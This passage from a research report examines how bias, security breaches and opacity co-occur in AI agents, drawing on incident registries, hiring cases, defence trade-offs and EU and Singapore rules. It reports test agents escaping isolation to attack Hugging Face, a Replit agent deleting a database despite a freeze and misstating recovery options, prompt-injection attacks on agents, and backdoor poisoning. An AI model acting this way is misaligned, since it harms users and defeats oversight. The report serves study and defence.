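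The attacks used fixed wording, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might do better. The test also covered only one stage of hiring, with invented CVs and no recruiter to catch mistakes. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. But the university's researchers found that reviewers tend to accept a model's biased recommendations unless the bias is obvious, so a recruiter might also accept a false "met" beside a required qualification.

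## In which real incidents did the risks occur together?

None of the best-documented incidents clearly combines bias, a security breach and opacity. The closest case involved xAI's chatbot, Grok. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it began raising a racially charged claim in unrelated conversations. xAI took nearly two days to explain why. But Grok was not making decisions about people, so nobody lost a job or a loan through unequal treatment. Several other incidents combined a breach with opacity. There is no good example of a hiring agent that was both biased and breached, partly because the most detailed list of agent incidents leaves out most cases of bias.

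### What incident records can show

Researchers can count only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security notices, press reports and legal records, and merged duplicate reports. They kept an event only if they could open a source and quote a supporting passage. The quotation confirms that a source made the claim, but some details may still be wrong.

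The registry separates realised harm to people or organisations from demonstrations of what could happen. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration.

In 336 of the events, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. This share cannot be used to estimate how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. It also depends heavily on who publishes. A single security research website supplied 75 of the 336 events, and the share rises to 40% without the ten largest sources.

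The full registry includes 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. Many security tests would not detect this kind of failure. For example, all 1,054 test cases in the InjecAgent benchmark include an attacker's instruction.

Realised harm occurred in 54% of events involving fully autonomous agents, compared with 8% of events involving agents that needed a person's approval for important actions. Kumar and colleagues say that this gap does not show that autonomy caused the difference, and their figures in the table below show why. Each cell gives the number of events with realised harm out of the total.

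| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in actual use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Flaw reported responsibly | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
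| All events | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Reported flaws and research demonstrations rarely involve harm. They make up 23 of the 25 approval-gated events, but only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Among attacks and failures in actual use, harm was common at every level of autonomy, probably because harmless failures seldom become public.

Kumar and colleagues also used the full registry to calculate what share of events would involve harm if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes. The shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones, so most of the gap disappears. The adjustment is rough because the approval-gated figure relies on very few events in actual use. Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous, but the registry data are not enough to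 tell.

It also cannot show how often bias accompanies a breach, because Kumar and colleagues excluded both audits of bias in models' output and non-generative software that ranks people or decides their eligibility, which includes many hiring tools. For 390 of the 487 events, the records do not show whether a control worked. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

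### How failures differ with autonomy

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of an agent, which includes chatbots and voice assistants. It covers 695 incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. In 453 incidents, the user took part in each step (low autonomy). In the other 242, the agent led the work and the user mainly delegated, approved or observed (high autonomy).

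All 12 kinds of failure the researchers found occurred at both levels of autonomy. Agents went beyond what the user had asked in about 38% of incidents at each level. However, in 54 of the high-autonomy incidents (22%), the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it in time, compared with six of the low-autonomy incidents (1%). In one case, a programming agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds.

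These counts cover only what people reported, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from them about how common each failure is. The incidents also span a decade, and most of the high-autonomy ones happened in its later years, so some differences may come from newer products. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 cases in all.

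Bias is hard to find in this collection because none of its 12 categories covers unfair treatment of a group. For example, an Asian student asked Playground AI, an image tool, to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Wang and colleagues classify this as an agent doing more than the user asked, so anyone counting bias incidents by category would miss it.

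The databases also omit details that would help explain an incident. Neither records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, or whether anyone could undo the result.

### Deciding whether risks occurred together

Finding out whether the risks occurred together therefore requires examining individual cases. A case counts here only if two or more of the risks arose in the same system during the same event, with evidence for each. That evidence could be a company's admission, a reproduction by outsiders or a court's finding. Claims in a lawsuit are only allegations until a court rules on them.

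Every language model is partly opaque, so opacity counts here only if someone affected by the incident or responsible for it needed to know something specific, such as who had changed an instruction, and could not find out when it mattered.

Companies' accounts of their own incidents require some caution. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) analysed responses to AI incidents using 9,705 database entries, each represented by one news article, but did not verify that organisations carried out the fixes they announced. They also draw on a crisis communication theory that treats scapegoating as a form of denial. A company's statement blaming one employee is good evidence that something went wrong, but weaker evidence about who approved it.

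### Grok's altered instructions

Grok answers users' questions publicly on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, it began replying to questions about baseball and television with comments about an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa, a claim that the country's government strongly denies. Grok called the claim controversial in many of these replies, so the bias was partly that it raised the subject at all.

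Late the next day, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Newsday (2025) reports that an employee made the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The incident was an insider breach because the employee's change bypassed xAI's review process, as the company admitted (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

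Evidence from outside xAI supports part of this account. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and received a reply about South Africa. She noted that Grok kept making almost the same points, whereas chatbots' answers usually vary, and concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response. Her test could not show whether managers had approved the hard-coding, and the public has only xAI's statement on that point.

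The event was also opaque. xAI had not yet published Grok's instructions, so users could see the strange replies but not the text that caused them. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, many of the replies were deleted within hours, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI's explanation left out what happened to the staff involved.

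Grok's own answers did not help explain its behaviour. CNBC Africa reports that Grok first told users it had been instructed to discuss the subject, then denied the next morning that anyone had programmed it to do so. Even the first answer was poor evidence, because Grok cited posts on X and news coverage of its behaviour and may have repeated other people's guesses about its instructions.

Whether the incident included bias depends on the definition. Grok gave unusual prominence to one side's political grievance about race, which many people would call bias. But there is no evidence of bias in the stricter sense of treating groups unequally, because nobody showed that Grok treated users of different races differently, and it did not judge applicants or customers. Grok was also barely an agent here. It posted replies without a person approving each one, but each reply was a single step rather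 than a longer task.

The incident is still useful because the order of events is fairly clear. The altered instructions caused the slanted replies, and keeping those instructions secret made the cause harder to find. Altered instructions also produced unequal decisions in experiments on education and lending.

Incident databases can obscure this connection. OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025) describes a malfunction that spread misinformation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072* opens by describing unsolicited content in unrelated conversations. A researcher searching only for security breaches might miss both.

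Similar problems recurred without a known breach. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic content. xAI blamed its own update to the code behind Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). After the May incident, xAI had promised to publish Grok's instructions. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the published history was missing a line xAI blamed for the July posts. The line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Anyone relying on the published instructions to check Grok's behaviour would not have seen it.

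### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

A year later, the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, combined a breach with opacity on a much larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) summarises what later investigations found. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

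METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the attack. They concluded that it seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring software worked, rather than at stealing the answers. No outsider had planted an instruction telling the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, Hugging Face could defend its systems but did not know whom to ask to shut the agents down. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Early accounts described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective, and they were not corrected until the detailed reports of 26 August.

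The opacity was temporary because the agents' messages survived, so investigators could count them and reconstruct much of what had happened. OpenAI failed to connect the activity to its own test in time, but not for lack of a record. There is no sign of bias, since the agents were not making decisions about groups of people.

California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged the break-in, but the claim that its safeguards broke the law is still only an allegation.

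### Replit and other agents that exceeded their authority

Replit's programming agent caused a smaller breach in July 2025, when it deleted a company founder's production database. The founder had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any. Kumar and colleagues classify the agent as semi-autonomous because it was working on a task the founder had delegated but ran several damaging commands without asking him to approve each one.

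The agent later wrote that it had deleted the database "without permission", which matches the result but does not explain why it ignored the freeze. The founder, Jason Lemkin, also said the agent had invented data and wrongly told him he could not restore the database. If his account is right, opacity made the breach worse, because a user who believed that claim would have given up on recoverable data. There is no evidence of bias in this incident.

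Wang and colleagues describe further cases in which people could not see what an agent was doing. An attacker gained access to the control panel of a cryptocurrency trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody noticed the queued instructions until about $106,200 had left the wallet. In another case, someone asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. It removed a folder containing about 15 years of family photographs.

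Other breaches left better evidence but were still not stopped in time. An attacker persuaded a financial company's agent to export 45,000 customer records by making the request sound like routine administration. Nobody had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left, so the company had no opportunity to prevent it.

A case involving Lovable, a service that builds applications from users' descriptions, is harder to classify. Its agent wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A programmer could have found the mistake by reading the code, but people often use such a service because they cannot program, so having access to the code may not have helped them find it.

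### The exposed McDonald's applications

The McHire case is closer to the hiring workflow, but only the breach is documented. McHire is a recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use, according to *Would you like an IDOR with that?* by the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry (ian.sh). Applicants talk to Olivia, a Paradox.ai chatbot that collects their details and gives them a personality test.

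In June 2025, Carroll and Curry found a login page for Paradox staff and entered "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant. They then applied for one of its jobs to see how the system handled an application.

Each conversation with Olivia had a number, and theirs was about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the server returned another applicant's contact details without checking whether their account had permission to see them. It also returned a token that would have let them log in as that applicant. They reported the problem on 30 June. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox confirmed the next day that it had fixed both flaws.

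Carroll and Curry say that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) disputes the scale, saying that most of the conversation records were not linked to a candidate and contained no personal information. If the conversation numbers give the total number of records, fewer than about 32 million contained personal data by Paradox's account. Both figures describe what an attacker could have reached, whereas Paradox says that the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained candidates' details, and that nobody else used the account.

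The weak password and the missing permission check that caused the leak were ordinary software failures in the systems around Olivia, not in the chatbot itself. The researchers tried prompt injection on Olivia and failed, apparently because it could give only preset replies.

Nobody has shown that McHire was biased. Its personality test asked applicants whether phrases such as "enjoys overtime" described them, which could put people with caring responsibilities or certain disabilities at a disadvantage, but Carroll and Curry examined access to the data, not hiring outcomes. Opacity is also hard to establish. Paradox overlooked the account for years, and its security tests missed the permission flaw, but the company says it can tell from its records who used the account.

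Paradox had a second security problem in June 2025, the same month as the first. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that malware on a Paradox developer's device stole hundreds of passwords, including some for accounts belonging to other large employers. Paradox said that few of the stolen passwords still worked. This problem should be counted separately because it involved an infected device, while the first involved a test account with a guessable password.

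### When only the company is the same

Workday, which sells software for managing staff, announced on 1 October 2025 that it had bought Paradox (Workday, 2025). Workday was already facing a lawsuit that alleged bias in its own screening software, and applicants' data had leaked at Paradox before Workday owned it. The bias claim and the leak are now both part of one company's history, although they arose separately.

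Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that the company's software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

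In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss bias claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, an argument the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

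A refusal to dismiss allows the claims to proceed but does not establish that they are true. At that stage, a judge asks whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if proven. More than 100 rejections also do not show bias by themselves, because a court would need to know how the software treated similar applicants who were younger, white or not disabled.

Workday also disclosed in August 2025 that attackers had obtained business contact details from a customer-relations system run by another company. That system did not screen job applicants, so the breach and the alleged bias did not arise in the same system. Similarly, the 2026 data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI work, is not evidence of how Mercor's software treated candidates.

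An investigator could establish a real connection by showing, for example, that an intruder had changed the screening rules and that rejections of older applicants then rose. The investigator would need records of the rules and of the outcomes for each age group, from before and after the change. A company investigating a breach will usually look for stolen data first and may never compare those records.

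### The cases by risk

In the table, "absent" means there is no known public evidence of the risk in that event. It does not mean anyone tested for it.

| Case | Bias | Security breach | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Slanted content documented; unequal treatment of people absent | Documented by xAI's admission | Documented: hidden instructions and a delayed explanation |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic content documented; unequal treatment of people absent | Absent: xAI blamed its own update | Documented: a line missing from the published instructions |
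| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Absent | Documented | Documented: source unknown for four days |
| Replit, July 2025 | Absent | Documented: deletion without permission | Alleged by the user |
| Cryptocurrency trading agent | Absent | Alleged in incident reports | Alleged in incident reports |
| McHire, June 2025 | Absent | Documented by the researchers and Paradox | Absent |
| Workday's screening software | Alleged in court | Absent: the 2025 breach involved another system | Absent from the reported claims |

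## Which safeguards reduce several risks, and which trade one for another?

An employer can reduce several risks by limiting what a hiring agent may do, recording the source of each input, and checking its work with something other than a language model. Other safeguards reduce one risk and increase another. For example, a detailed trace makes an agent less opaque but gives a thief more personal data to steal. Researchers have measured such trade-offs in trained models, but the evidence for agents is still mostly argument rather than measurement.

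### Trade-offs in trained models

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed research on how a defence against one machine-learning risk raises or lowers others, including bias. To keep out poisoned data, developers may discard unusual training records, but this can remove too many records from minority groups. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can influence a model, tends to lower accuracy more for minority groups than for others. Explanations can reveal bias, but they also make it easier to copy a model or to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

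The three researchers conjecture that overfitting and memorisation cause these side effects. A model overfits if it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. It memorises a record if it gets that record right mainly because it trained on it:

mem = P(correct after training with the record) − P(correct after training without it).

A defence that reduces memorisation protects privacy but hurts minority groups, possibly because models tend to memorise rare records.

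Duddu and colleagues predict a defence's side effect on another risk by looking for a factor that affects both. For instance, fairness training makes a model's outputs for different groups harder to tell apart. This should also make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct people's data from those outputs, because reconstruction works better when the groups are easy to tell apart.

One test used census records and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Fairness training raised the rate at which the model predicted a high income for women from 30% to 91% of the rate for men. It also raised an attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, but lowered the model's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%. The privacy benefit disappeared when the model used 20 or 30 facts about each person instead of 10, so a developer can't assume that an interaction measured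 in one system will appear in another.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, studied which defences work together. They predict a conflict if a later defence undoes an earlier one or removes a weakness the earlier one relies on. For example, a company may teach a model a secret response to prove ownership, but later training against manipulated inputs can erase it. Their method scored 90% on eight combinations from earlier research and 86% on 30 new ones, averaging its accuracy on combinations that work and combinations that don't. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible if developers apply them at different stages, scored 40% and 36%.

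*Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) extended this work to a language model, Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers altered some of its 67,349 training records to plant a backdoor, a trigger word that makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer. With 67 altered records, differential privacy at its stricter setting cut the trigger's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 673 altered records, the trigger still worked 50.2% of the time, and with 3,367 it worked 98.6% of the time. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, which does little when thousands of records contain the same backdoor. Testing the defence with only one of these amounts could therefore give a misleading picture of how well it works.

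Real systems also need more than two defences, while *Landseer* (2026) notes that earlier research combined at most two at a time.

All of this work concerns trained models, mostly classifiers, not agent workflows. An employer who rents a model usually can't retrain it, and memorisation doesn't explain why a log leaks or why a recruiter's account has access to too many files.

### Conflicts between safeguards for agents

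**Traces and privacy.** The trace of an agent handling 2,000 job applications may contain 2,000 CVs, along with anything applicants wrote about their health or families. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) counts both leaks from logged tool use and missing audit trails as security failures. Neither paper measures this conflict or provides evidence of how often traces leak.

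Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving people access only to the parts of a trace they need, and deleting routine data sooner than evidence of an incident. The hiring software could also store a reference to each CV instead of another copy. That would leave less to steal, but an investigator could no longer check a summary once the employer had deleted the original.

Explaining a hiring agent's scoring rules can help applicants correct mistakes, but it can also help dishonest applicants write better fakes. Researchers have measured a similar conflict in classifiers, where attackers who receive explanations need fewer queries to copy a model. For hiring agents, the conflict has only been argued. Some applicants already hide copied job requirements in their CVs, but nobody has measured whether more detailed explanations would increase this. An employer can limit the problem by explaining decisions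 in terms of facts it can verify. For example, telling an applicant that the agent found no nursing licence helps her if she has one, but it helps a dishonest applicant very little if the employer checks licences.

**Bias tests and demographic data.** Employers often remove details such as ethnicity to protect applicants, but then they cannot compare results between ethnic groups. The study of hidden text in hireEZ's CVs had this problem. No one has measured how much bias goes unnoticed for this reason. A counterfactual test avoids part of the problem by using invented names, but it would not show whether the summariser loses more detail from CVs by real applicants who write in a second language.

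**Filters and false alarms.** A strict filter for prompt injection may block some groups more often than others. Studies of classifiers surveyed by Duddu and colleagues measured a similar problem, in which outlier removal flagged minority records too often, especially in larger datasets. For agents, the conflict is argued rather than measured, because the hireEZ study did not report false alarms by group. An employer could reduce the harm by sending flagged CVs to a recruiter instead of rejecting them, but this would add work.

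### Measures that serve more than one aim

Limiting an agent's permissions can help with both bias and breaches. If the scorer can't open applicants' dates of birth, it can't leak them or use them directly to mark down older people. It might still infer age from a graduation year, so the employer would need to test for age bias. An auditor with separate access to the dates could do that without exposing them to the agent.

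Permissions work best when the software around the model enforces them. In the CV-screening test, telling the models who could change a hiring rule greatly reduced compliance with unauthorised requests, but a model can still disobey an instruction. One developer whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said that such instructions "are not really constraints". Another developer's team restricted which tools an agent could combine, so an agent with access to confidential sales data could never send it to a web search.

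Marking the source of an input reduced compliance further in the same test. If the marks stay in the trace, an investigator can also use them to see whether a disputed claim came from the applicant, a recruiter or another agent, but not whether the claim is true.

Records of each step the agent takes help with all three risks. An auditor can compare the agent's summaries of men's and women's CVs, and a security team can see which files it opened. The records are most useful if the agent cannot edit them. They also create the privacy problem described above, so an employer should first decide what it needs to reconstruct a decision, instead of storing everything.

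Making actions reversible limits the damage whatever the cause. The hiring workflow could hold rejections for two days to give the employer time to compare results between groups and check for tampering. Some developers in Lee and colleagues' study used reversible actions, but two pointed out that not every action can be undone.

A check that does not use a language model is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. A fixed rule could block any payment to an unapproved account. In the experiments on student grades, a conventional predictor cut the average effect of tampering with one agent by 74%. But a predictor trained on past hiring decisions may learn the prejudices of the people who made them, so the employer needs to test it for bias too.

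### What 35 IBM developers put first

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different IBM product teams about the agents they were building. Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that worried them most from a list of eight that included fairness. Ten kinds of risk emerged from the discussions, and bias was not among them.

| Risk | Developers who raised it | Closest of the three risks |
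|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate models | 19 | None |
| Unexplainable or untraceable actions | 16 | Opacity |
| Sharing confidential or personal information | 14 | Security breach |
| Attacks on tools and other resources | 10 | Security breach |
| Violating the agent's policies | 8 | Security breach |
| Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 | Opacity |
| Unclear accountability | 8 | Opacity |
| Compounding errors | 7 | None |
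| Compounding delays | 4 | None |
| Unauthorised use | 3 | Security breach |

The absence of bias does not show that these products were fair. The most common fields were customer support and IT, with seven developers each, and agents in those fields may rarely choose between people. All the developers worked for one company and had already tried to address risks, so other developers may have different priorities.

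Each developer then ranked five risks, drawn at random from those they had called relevant to their product. The exercise could not produce one overall ranking, but developers said they prioritized risks that threatened the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), its adoption by users (13), its reliability in production (12), legal compliance (11) or business goals (9). A bias that no customer notices could rank low on all of these except compliance, so legal duties are especially important for fairness.

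The developers' controls often worked by making the product less agentic. Fifteen developers restricted how far the agent could adapt, and one of them replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. Eight limited the agent's tools or how it could use them, seven required human approval, and five gave the agent easier goals. Twelve described a trade-off with performance, and 22 said controls increased engineering costs.

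Fixing the order of an agent's steps limits some tasks more than others. An employer loses little by doing so in hiring, because the steps are much the same for every applicant. A fixed order also makes it harder for planted text to redirect the agent, but it does not stop bias in one step from affecting later ones.

Seventeen developers worried that their controls were themselves inconsistent. Many used a language model to check another model's work, which one developer described as "introducing another point of failure". These checks may still catch mistakes, but an employer should measure how many they catch before relying on them.

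### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Four of those requirements directly concern bias, breaches and opacity.

| Subject | What the Act requires | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Providers must examine training and test data for biases likely to cause discrimination, and take steps to reduce them | Bias |
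| Logging | The system must record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Opacity and breaches |
| Transparency | Providers must give customers enough information to interpret the output and use the system properly | Opacity |
| Security | The system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses | Breaches |

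None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law was published on 24 July 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that it is in force. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for employment systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. A grace period exempts many systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly.

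Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

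The amending law also addresses the conflict between privacy and bias testing. A new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they protect the people concerned. Sensitive data includes ethnicity and health but not sex or age, which employers may already be able to use for such tests under ordinary data protection rules.

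The data duty mainly covers the data used to build and test a system, so it may not cover a slanted document that an agent retrieves later. Employers will have to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, which may fill part of that gap. The security duty focuses on attacks by outsiders, so an agent that exceeds its authority without being attacked fits better under the Act's separate requirements for robustness and human oversight.

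Jenkins and colleagues also point out that the Act divides its duties between roles such as provider and deployer, but one agent may combine parts from many companies. They argue that human oversight works only if the person responsible can see what is happening, has the power and authority to intervene, and has a procedure to follow. A recruiter who receives only final scores would not meet the first condition. Even before the Act's duties apply, EU data protection law provides some safeguards for automated decisions, including human intervention in certain cases.

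### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The first part encourages organisations to decide before deployment how much an agent may do, when restricting its access is usually easiest.

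The framework covers all agents, including those that would fall outside the EU's high-risk category. It applies to organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, whether they build or buy them, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An employer, for example, could not avoid responsibility for a discriminatory rejection or a leaked CV by blaming the agent.
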